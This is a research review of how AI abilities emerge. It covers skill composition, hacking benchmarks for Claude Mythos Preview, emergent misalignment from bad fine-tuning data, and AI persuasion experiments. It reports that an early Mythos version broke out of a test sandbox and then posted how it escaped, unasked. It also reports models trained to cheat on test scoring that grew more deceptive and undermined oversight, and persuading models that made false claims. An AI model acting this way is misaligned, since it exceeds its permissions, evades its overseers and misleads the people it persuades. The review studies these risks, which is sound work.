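Most real tasks need several skills at once. To study this, Arora and Goyal model language as a graph that connects skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, with pieces of text between a paragraph and a few pages long. A skill is connected to a text if a reader needs it to understand the text. They assume that each text needs k skills, drawn at random. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on questions about texts that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on questions about texts that need both.

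There are far too many combinations of skills for the training text to contain them all. With 10,000 skills, there are about 400 trillion sets of four. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10 trillion words, divided into texts of 1,000 words that use eight skills each. That makes 10 billion texts with 70 sets of four in each, so the training text contains at most 700 billion different sets, less than 0.2 percent of the total. If the model were competent at even 10 percent of all sets, almost none of those would have appeared in its training text.

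Arora and Goyal use the scaling law to show that a model will be competent at 10 percent of the sets, which this calculation doesn't establish. They first show that a model with few errors cannot lack many skills. In a simple example, each text needs eight randomly drawn skills, and a model fails if it lacks any of them. A model that lacked 20 percent of all skills would fail on 83 percent of texts. To fail on only 10 percent, it can lack no more than about 1.3 percent of skills. The actual theorem also allows for partial weaknesses and for the least favorable distribution of errors.

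The next step extends this result to pairs of skills:

1. Paste the texts together at random in twos, and count a double text as a failure if the model fails on either half. A model that fails on 10 percent of single texts fails on at most 20 percent of double ones.
2. Take a larger model that fails on only 5 percent of single texts. It fails on at most 10 percent of double ones.
3. Each double text uses 16 randomly drawn skills, which can just as well count as eight random pairs.
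4. The larger model therefore has the same figures for pairs (10 percent failures, eight pairs per text) as the smaller model had for single skills. The theorem gives the same guarantee.

Halving the excess loss takes about ten times the scale. If a model is reasonably good at single skills, a model ten times larger should be about as good at pairs of skills, and one a hundred times larger about as good at sets of four. These are minimum gains, so real ones could be faster. The theory also predicts gradual improvement, and Arora and Goyal think "slow emergence" is the more accurate term for most tasks.

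The pasting step also seems to be the weakest part of the argument. The two skills in a pair may come from unrelated texts, so the model counts as competent at the pair if it understands both texts, even if it could never use one skill to help with the other. The theory also covers only comprehension of text like the training text, not tasks that people rarely write about or carrying out a long plan.

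*Skill-Mix* (2023) provides more direct evidence. It tests whether a model can write a passage on a given topic that shows several given skills. After the researchers removed the most common skills, GPT-4 earned full marks on about 12 percent of attempts with five skills and 8 percent of those with six. The researchers estimated how often each skill and topic occurs in the training text and concluded that more than a third of the successful passages combined skills and topics that never occurred together there. The estimate is rough because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, but the results are hard to explain as copying.

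Developers can also train the ability to combine skills. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024) fine-tuned two much smaller models on passages that combined several skills, including about 1,000 that combined four. When one of the models was then asked to combine five skills, it earned full marks on more than 15 percent of attempts that used skills and topics from the training set. Across all skills and topics, it did so in 6 percent of attempts, below the 11 percent that the researchers took as a sign of text unlike anything in the training data.

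*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) presents a later theory with stricter conditions for combining skills. Two skills can combine only if they occur together often enough in the training text, through several different concepts, and only after the model has learned the simpler skills that both depend on. A developer might therefore be able to prevent a dangerous ability by removing the training texts that bring two skills together. If Arora and Goyal are right, however, this will do little as long as each skill is common elsewhere. Both theories describe idealised text, so a developer cannot use either to decide which passages to remove.

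### What carries over from coding

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results rather than for matching existing text. For example, a developer might give it a faulty program and automatic checks that a correct program would pass. Training reinforces the attempts that pass, which tend to involve reading unfamiliar code, guessing the cause of a problem, testing the guess and trying something else when it is wrong. On tasks that last for hours, the model also has to keep track of what it has tried.

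None of those steps is specific to repairing programs, and someone looking for security flaws does much the same things. Even one general habit, such as noticing a failed step and retrying it, can make a big difference on long tasks, as the ten-step example showed.

Anthropic's experience before 2026 fits this account. Anthropic reports that its researchers found in 2025 that language models not fine-tuned for cybersecurity could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers, but only with a purpose-built toolkit. In a later post, Anthropic described its models' success in hacking exercises as a byproduct of building generally useful assistants. Neither is based on a controlled comparison, which would require training two copies of a model, one with the coding tasks and one without, and testing both on hacking.

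### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

The most prominent example so far is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected partners, largely because of its hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company ran 35 challenges from Cybench, a set of exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve hidden text, and that the model solved every one on all ten tries. Harder tests are more informative because a perfect score leaves no room to measure further progress.

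Two of these tests come from university researchers. In ExploitGym, the model receives details of a known flaw and has to turn it into a working attack within two hours. ExploitBench does the same for flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs, and gives its top grade for full control of that component. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for Anthropic, which ran its own models on both tests. ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts.

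The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports an independent test called The Last Ones in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from first exploration to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model.

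| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description | 67% | 83% | Anthropic |
| ExploitGym: working attacks on 898 known flaws | 15 | 157 | Cheng and colleagues |
| ExploitBench: full control, out of 41 known flaws | 0 | 21 | Cheng and colleagues |
| The Last Ones: average steps completed, out of 32 | 16 | 22 | AI Security Institute |
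| The Last Ones: attempts that completed all 32 steps | none | 3 of 10 | AI Security Institute |

Mythos Preview finished roughly 220 steps in its ten attempts, 96 of them in the three complete attempts. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, not much more than the average for Opus 4.6. This suggests that some stretch of the attack is much harder than the rest, and that Mythos Preview sometimes got through it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps into nine milestones, so the steps are not independent or equally difficult.

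Ten attempts are also too few to give a precise success rate. With three successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 combined attempts succeeded, Mythos Preview would get all three by chance about one time in ten. The ExploitGym result is better evidence of a large improvement because it is based on far more tasks.

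The AI Security Institute also reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of single tasks that need expert skill. No model had completed any of these tasks before April 2025. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, and that its performance against well-defended ones is unknown. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office network before reaching the machinery. The institute reports that a newer version of the model later completed both simulations.

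Some of the other numbers also need qualifying. The ExploitGym runs had standard security protections switched off. In a test on an old version of the Firefox browser, Anthropic found that almost all of Mythos Preview's successes relied on the same two flaws. The news site Claw Times, citing Anthropic's red-team blog, reports that the model produced 181 working attacks on Firefox's program engine, compared with two in several hundred tries for Opus 4.6. Such a count measures reliability more than how many different flaws the model could use. When Anthropic removed the two flaws from the test, Mythos Preview still did much better than earlier models. In total, it could use four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could use only one, and not reliably.

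### How large the jump was

Some people suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested this in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) by combining about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 13 months, so the model was very probably ahead, but by an uncertain amount. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

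The benchmarks in the index mostly measure how well a model turns a known flaw into a working attack. Finding flaws is a separate skill, and Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at it. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations was 142 percent above its 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model to find flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the disclosed flaws on the same budget.

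Maintainers of the widely used program curl had reportedly already searched its code with several other AI tools, which allows a rough comparison with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But one project whose code had already been searched so heavily isn't enough to show whether the model is better. Epoch AI thinks its main advantages in finding flaws are fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws are serious. It concludes that the model's abilities are not just hype, and that Claude Mythos 5, released in June, is modestly better.

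According to Epoch AI, Anthropic later revised the system card's CyberGym score for Opus 4.6 from 67 to 74 percent. That cuts Mythos Preview's lead from 16 points to 9.

### Whether Anthropic trained for it

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a post dated 7 April 2026 (listed in T3-CIDERS, 2026), Anthropic's red team wrote that the company "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities. They "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (both quoted in Claw Times). If this is right, Mythos Preview is a clear example of ordinary programming skills carrying over to hacking.

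What the statement rules out depends on the meaning of "explicitly". *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, restated it as the stronger claim that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks. The quoted words do not go that far, and Anthropic's work on an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives reason to doubt the stronger claim. Anthropic had assigned a small research team to improve that model's skills in areas such as finding and repairing flaws in code. It wanted those skills for defence, but an attacker also has to find a flaw before using it. If Mythos Preview's training included similar tasks, its hacking skills would be partly a side effect of deliberate security training.

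Another possibility is that Anthropic trained the model directly on simulated attacks. There are good technical reasons to think this would work. Reinforcement learning does best on tasks where a computer can easily check the result, and checking whether an attack succeeded is far easier than devising one. The supply of software to practise on is practically unlimited. A company that already trains models on long programming tasks and tests them for hacking has most of the necessary equipment. Mythos Preview also improved most in hacking and programming, and large gains in a narrow skill tend to come from training aimed at that skill, whereas a bigger pre-training run usually brings moderate gains across many skills.

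That last argument is weakened by the fact that general progress can produce a sudden jump in scores on a test that counts only complete successes. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6 succeeded about 2 percent of the time and Mythos Preview about 17 percent. If each attack took ten independent steps, the success rate per step would have risen from about 66 to 84 percent. That improvement is substantial, but special training is not the only possible explanation for it.

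There is also some evidence of broad improvement. Anthropic combines scores from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks into one index. In the period leading up to Mythos Preview, the index rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the earlier period ends. The company attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but keeps the details secret. Those advances could have been in pre-training, reinforcement learning or the choice of training tasks, so we can't tell from them where the hacking skills came from.

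Training for defensive security seems likely to have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't show whether Anthropic also trained the model to attack. Direct training on attacks would be hard to reconcile with the company's statement unless the company meant "explicitly" very narrowly.

A list of the tasks used in reinforcement learning, with the share that involved security, would do much to settle the question, but Anthropic has not published one. The system card describes the training data only as a mix of public, private and synthetic material, and the later training as work to turn the model into an assistant with the intended values. Test scores from successive stages of training would also help. A rise in hacking scores during general programming tasks, before any security tasks, would support Anthropic's explanation. Training a second copy without any security tasks would provide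 the best evidence, but it would be very expensive for a model of this size.

Other developers' models could provide indirect evidence. If a small, openly available model reached a similar level after training on simulated attacks, it would show that direct training is enough to produce the ability, though not that Anthropic used it. If models verifiably trained only on ordinary programming made the same jump, Anthropic's explanation would look much stronger.

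The answer affects who will have such a model next. If hacking ability follows from general programming skill, every company that builds a good enough programming assistant will also produce a capable hacking tool, whether it means to or not. If the ability depends on special training, a company can leave that training out, but a much smaller group could add it and might not need a model as large as Mythos Preview.

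### When training changes behaviour instead

Training can also change how a model tends to behave in ways nobody planned. In the best-known example, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that had a security flaw. The fine-tuned model gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do if it were ruler of the world.

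The controls show that insecure code alone did not cause this. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not appear when the fine-tuning examples contained secure code, or when they contained insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant. An assistant that inserts a flaw into someone's program without telling them is behaving badly, which is not true of one that provides a flawed example for a class on request.

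OpenAI researchers repeated the experiment and extended it beyond programming in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). They had GPT-4o write correct and incorrect advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and then fine-tuned copies of the model on 6,000 examples of each kind. They asked each copy 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Copies trained on incorrect advice in any of the fields became broadly misaligned, unlike those trained on correct advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice, so developers who only skim their training data may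 miss harmful examples.

The effect appears in models from more than one company and with more than one training method. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested two OpenAI models and two from the Qwen family, with 30 answers to each of eight questions. Alignment scores fell in all four after fine-tuning on insecure code. Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning. They rewarded o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, for wrong answers. A reward is a number and carries far less information than 6,000 written examples, so the researchers suspect that training draws on something already present in the model.

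Wang and colleagues argue that pre-training teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, because it has to predict text by and about all of them, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the unpleasant ones. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns called features. They compared about 2.1 million features in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning, picked the 1,000 whose activity had increased most, and strengthened each in turn. They found ten that strongly controlled misalignment. Strengthening the most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned copies. Some of the retrained o3-mini models mentioned a "bad boy" character in their written reasoning.

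*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62 percent. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on those documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on questions and answers based on the same content did. A model seems to learn what villains are like from stories, then start to behave like one when it is trained to answer as a villain.

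Fine-tuning on bad examples must do more than wear away a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests. Beforehand, this version gave misaligned answers 7 percent of the time, in a few narrow areas such as conversations with vulnerable users. After fine-tuning on incorrect advice, it became about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version did after the same fine-tuning.

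Fine-tuning changed how often GPT-4o wrote insecure code or a villain's lines unasked, but it did not give the model a new ability. GPT-4o could already write insecure code, and in OpenAI's version of the experiment it had produced the flawed training examples itself. Experiments on its internal features show that it could also already write a villain's lines. A test of the model's best performance might therefore give the same result before and after fine-tuning, and a developer who ran no other test would miss the change.

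Propensities can also be easier to reverse than abilities. The model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on insecure code stopped giving misaligned answers on their test after further training on about 200 harmless examples. That result may be too optimistic, because *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave the bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the conversation triggers it. GPT-4o models whose training mix included insecure code gave more misaligned answers to the same questions when the prompt looked like a programming task, so a developer who asked only the plain questions would have underestimated the problem.

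Bad training did not always produce broad misalignment. Wang and colleagues found none in models that had learned to cheat on the scoring of real programming tasks, but they did find more deception and more attempts to undermine human oversight. This case is closer to what can happen by accident in ordinary training, since a developer who rewards passing the tests may also reward cheating on them.

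The more capable a model is, the more damage its rare bad behaviour can do. During one test of an early version of Mythos Preview, a simulated user told the model to break out of a closed test computer and send a message to a researcher. It succeeded, and then, without being asked, posted details of how it had escaped on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic believes that the model was trying too hard to complete its task and had no hidden aim of its own. The company rates the finished model as its best behaved to that date on nearly every measure, but also as probably the one whose bad behaviour poses the most risk, because its mistakes could do more damage and people would trust it with more. Anthropic urged its partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to undo.

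## Persuasion: how the ability grows and what drives it

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly than hacking or help with biology, because they can let a model argue with thousands of volunteers and see whether any change their minds. Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and the AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments. In these experiments, models became more persuasive slowly as they got larger, but could improve much faster when someone changed their post-training or told them what kind of argument to use.

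### How to measure a change of mind

In a typical experiment, participants rate how far they agree with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer assigns each of them at random either to a conversation with a model that argues for the statement or to a control group that gets no such argument. Everyone then rates the statement again. The effect, in percentage points, is

effect = average final rating with persuasion − average final rating in the control group

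If the first group ends at 61 and the control group at 52, the effect is 9 points. The researchers need a control group because people's answers also change between the two ratings for other reasons. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, and the researchers use the first rating to correct for chance differences that remain.

An average effect gives little information about individuals. An average of 9 points could mean that everyone moved by 9 points, or that one person in ten moved by 90 and the rest didn't move. Neither is the same as 9 percent of people switching sides.

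Asking people how persuasive a message seems is cheaper than measuring its effect on their opinions. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) criticises OpenAI for relying mainly on such impressions when it assessed its o1 model. Earlier research found that these impressions rarely match a message's actual effect, so a developer who uses them could overestimate or underestimate how persuasive a model is.

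### Slow gains from size

The first large test of how model size affects persuasion used written messages. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of roughly 200 words on ten American policy issues. They recruited 25,982 American adults, who read a message from a model, a message from a human researcher, or nothing. To make the comparison fair, they gave all the openly available models the same general fine-tuning.

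A model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 points. Each tenfold increase in the number of parameters added 2.9 points (1.26 points per unit of the natural logarithm). Going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore brings the same gain as going from 100 billion to a trillion, at a far lower cost. The leading commercial models in the test, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a 7-billion-parameter model. No model significantly beat the human researchers.

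Hackenburg and colleagues then traced the larger models' advantage to a score out of 3 for whether a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Message length and emotional or moral language did not explain the advantage. Models that scored 2 or less persuaded nobody, and once the researchers adjusted for the score, size no longer had a significant effect. The best models already had full marks, so the researchers expected further increases in size to add little persuasiveness. They had not planned this analysis, and because size and the score rise together, their effects are hard to separate.

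The version *PNAS* published in 2025 has a narrower title, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. The restriction to single messages turned out to matter, because a model in conversation can answer objections and keep adding arguments. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The study involved 42,357 people, and the commonly cited figure of 76,977 participants counts some of them more than once. Their conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points with a 200-word message and by about 9 points in conversation.

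Each tenfold increase in training compute still added 1.59 points to the persuasive effect (95 percent interval 1.07 to 2.13), across models whose compute differed by a factor of more than 10,000. If training compute kept growing tenfold every 1.2 years, as in the trend Kearns plotted, this growth alone would add about 1.3 points a year to an effect that was already about 10 points.

Persuasiveness rose most clearly with the size of the training run among the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues had fine-tuned in the same way, by 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, the rise was 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. For the models people use, the size of the training run therefore hardly helped predict persuasiveness.

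### Faster gains from post-training

The clearest example is a pair of GPT-4o versions that OpenAI released about seven months apart. The August 2024 version moved opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. In a direct comparison, the gap was 3.50 points. According to the compute formula, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute to get the same gain by making the model larger. The newer version also moved opinions more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

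The researchers assume that the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in post-training, but they could not see what OpenAI had changed. OpenAI may not have been trying to make the model more persuasive, since training it to give ordinary users more detailed answers might well have the same effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose. Their more successful method used a reward model, a second model that predicts how well a reply will work:

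1. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, along with how far the person's opinion had moved.
2. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict the change of opinion. This copy was the reward model.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

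The method does not change the persuading model, so it can only pick the best of the replies that model already writes. The gain depends on how much those replies differ. If their true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and the reward model's scores have a correlation of r with those effects, the reply chosen from 12 will beat the average one by about 1.63 × r × s. If the replies are nearly identical, s is close to zero and even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing.

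This may be why the results varied so much. Two open Llama models gained 2.32 points from a starting effect of 7.3, while commercial models gained only 0.63 points from 9.8. The researchers suspect that companies' post-training had made the commercial models' replies more alike. According to the 2025 preprint of *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

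The other method was to fine-tune the Llama models on about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations. It added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. Perhaps many of those conversations succeeded because the participant was easy to persuade, in which case the models had little to learn from them.

A model with 8 billion parameters can run on a good laptop, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited resources could use these techniques to get around the safeguards on commercial models. But the system they tested also needed a larger reward model, a version of GPT-4o that they had trained through OpenAI's service. Anyone who wanted to avoid relying on OpenAI would need another reward model and the conversations to train it on. At nine minutes each, 56,283 conversations would take about 8,400 hours and cost roughly £100,000 at £12 an hour, a typical rate for such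 participants. A political party or a government could easily afford this, but a lone fraudster probably couldn't unless somebody published the data.

### Arguing with facts

Prompting also made a large difference, at no cost. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The plainest, simply to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.3 points. An instruction to supply plenty of facts and evidence produced 10.6 points, 27 percent more. Two methods with a good reputation among political scientists did worse than the plain instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views at length before arguing. Both may still work well when people use them, since the experiment tested only their use by models.

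To test whether facts were responsible, the researchers counted the checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, at about 0.30 points per extra claim. The correlation across instructions was 0.77, but with only eight instructions, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99. The instructions also changed more than the number of claims. The reward model also tended to pick replies with more claims. This evidence makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it.

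Personalisation increased persuasion much less than many had feared, by 0.43 points on average and by no more than 1 point in any version. The researchers told some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In other versions, they trained the persuading model or the reward model with nine further details, such as age, education and party. The experiment measured only the benefit of having more information in advance. Every participant also reveals something about their views during a conversation, and a model can use that to tailor its arguments even without prior information.

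It is worrying that persuasion depends on the number of claims, because the models became less accurate as they made more of them. Overall, an automated checker that agreed well with professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of claims as more accurate than not. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 percent when the researchers asked for facts, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. That version was also about 13 points less accurate overall than the August 2024 version, which was less persuasive.

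The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary of the research, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it makes more claims, and then fall back on weaker ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how persuasive AI could be if someone combined the best model, instruction and training. They picked the 500 conversations that looked most promising from those conditions and found an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which about seven (30 percent) were false or misleading, compared with about one in the average condition.

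### Models against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends on supplying facts, a model should have an advantage over any person, since no one can type as fast. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this between October 2025 and May 2026 in the study of competitive debaters mentioned at the start. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or a model. The commercial models tested included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. For the opinion experiments, they received no extra training, only an instruction to use facts.

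| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect on opinions (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Skill varied within each group, but no individual reliably matched the models. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48 percent of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to a person, depending on the group.

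Next, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then used 54 percent more claims, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not significant. Measured against the models in the same experiment, the debaters' deficit went from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table compares them with the models' average over three experiments.)

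Limiting the models to human length and speed worked better. An unrestricted model replied in under a second with 294 words on average, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues imposed these limits, the models lost their lead over the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants rated them lower, mainly on the strength of their arguments and how much they taught, and less on how understood they made people feel.

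This is better evidence for the role of information than the comparison of prompts, because the researchers changed the supply of information directly. From the reported increase, the coached debaters must have made only four or five claims per conversation, yet they did as well as a restricted model that made 12. Apparently either a debater's claim was more persuasive than a model's, or the debaters had other skills that compensated. The restriction also changed both the length and the timing of replies, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims, measured on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in effect. On that scale, going from 5 claims to 10 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40.

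Participants were poor judges of accuracy. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with their feeling that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims give a persuader no particular advantage in such a conversation, but there is no penalty for making them, so accuracy depends on whoever builds and instructs the model.

### From opinions to actions

A change of opinion does not always lead to action. In the last of the four experiments, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as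 much. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimated difference of 14.7 pence is more precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

The strategies that best change people's opinions may be less effective at getting them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked British participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 in another. The second experiment compared eight strategies. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best at increasing support for the petition, but it raised the share who signed by the least, 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies raised it by the most, 23.7 points.

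One explanation is that the two results came from different people. Opinions moved mainly among participants who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. Facts can persuade doubters, but supporters who haven't signed need prompting rather than more evidence.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures. This is limited evidence, because one experiment had only 15 conditions and the other had eight. With 15 conditions, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true correlation as high as about 0.55. The ranking of the strategies is more informative, and it means a developer who tests only for changes of opinion could misjudge how well a model gets people to act.

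### What remains after months

Most of the effect wears off. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in the *Science* experiments retained 36 to 42 percent of the original change. In the study of debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither kind of persuader had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

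A conversation with a model in the week before a vote could therefore matter much more than one a year earlier. But the effect may not always fade. These participants mostly had one conversation on each issue, so the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations every few weeks could sustain the change in opinion or increase it.

### An ability that comes with being informative

These experiments suggest how persuasive ability can arise without anyone intending it. Companies train models to recall relevant facts, write clearly and answer quickly because customers want those things. A model that does all three can also produce 37 claims for one side of an argument in about 15 minutes. The models that beat the debaters needed only an instruction to do so.

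Models became more persuasive gradually as they grew, as expected when the score counts every small shift of opinion. Persuasion is therefore a poor example of an ability that appears suddenly with scale. The weakest models in the 2024 study are a partial exception, because a message must be coherent and on topic before it can persuade anyone. Above that level, the abrupt gains came from post-training and prompts. A developer that repeated its persuasion tests only after a larger training run would have missed the jump between the two versions of GPT-4o.

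Some people did anticipate this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that he expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence. The *Science* paper pointed out that models might overtake even elite human persuaders because they can produce so much information at once. But the 2024 study predicted that larger models would write only slightly more persuasive messages, and its results could not have shown what conversation and new post-training would add.

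### The cost of getting someone to listen

All of these effects come from people who agreed to take part for pay. In the opinion experiments with debaters and canvassers, the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and few voters would talk to a stranger for that long. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it, and most experiments measure only the second. As a hypothetical example, an advertisement that changes the minds of 1 percent of a million viewers persuades 10,000 people. A chatbot that persuades 10 percent of the people who talk to it needs 100,000 willing listeners to match that.

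Chen and colleagues ran two experiments with more than 10,000 people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same immigration policy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues. Whether the chatbot said it was a human or an AI made no difference. Including the cost of reaching people, they estimate that a chatbot would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They still think chatbots were not a substantial threat to democracy in 2025, because campaigns can reach far more people with advertising than they can get to chat.

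Their results look less impressive for AI than Hackenburg's, partly because they compared chatbots with polished videos instead of people typing. Their models were also older, and their prompts told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and show vulnerability. This approach resembles deep canvassing, which did worse than a plain instruction in the *Science* experiments. A newer model told to use facts would probably do better, though the cost of finding an audience would remain.

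The format of the contest with human experts also suited the model. Canvassers normally work face to face, but here they had to type, and the chat window did not let them or the other human persuaders paste in prepared material or start writing while they waited for a reply. A model loses much of its speed advantage when it has to speak its answers aloud, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. The persuaders were also strangers to the people they tried to persuade, so a friend or a family doctor might do much better than the debaters did.

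People's attention may become easier for persuaders to get. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and nobody has to pay to reach them. The companies that run those chatbots are best placed to use that audience, since they decide which views their models will argue for.

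## Manipulation: how it differs from persuasion and how it is tested

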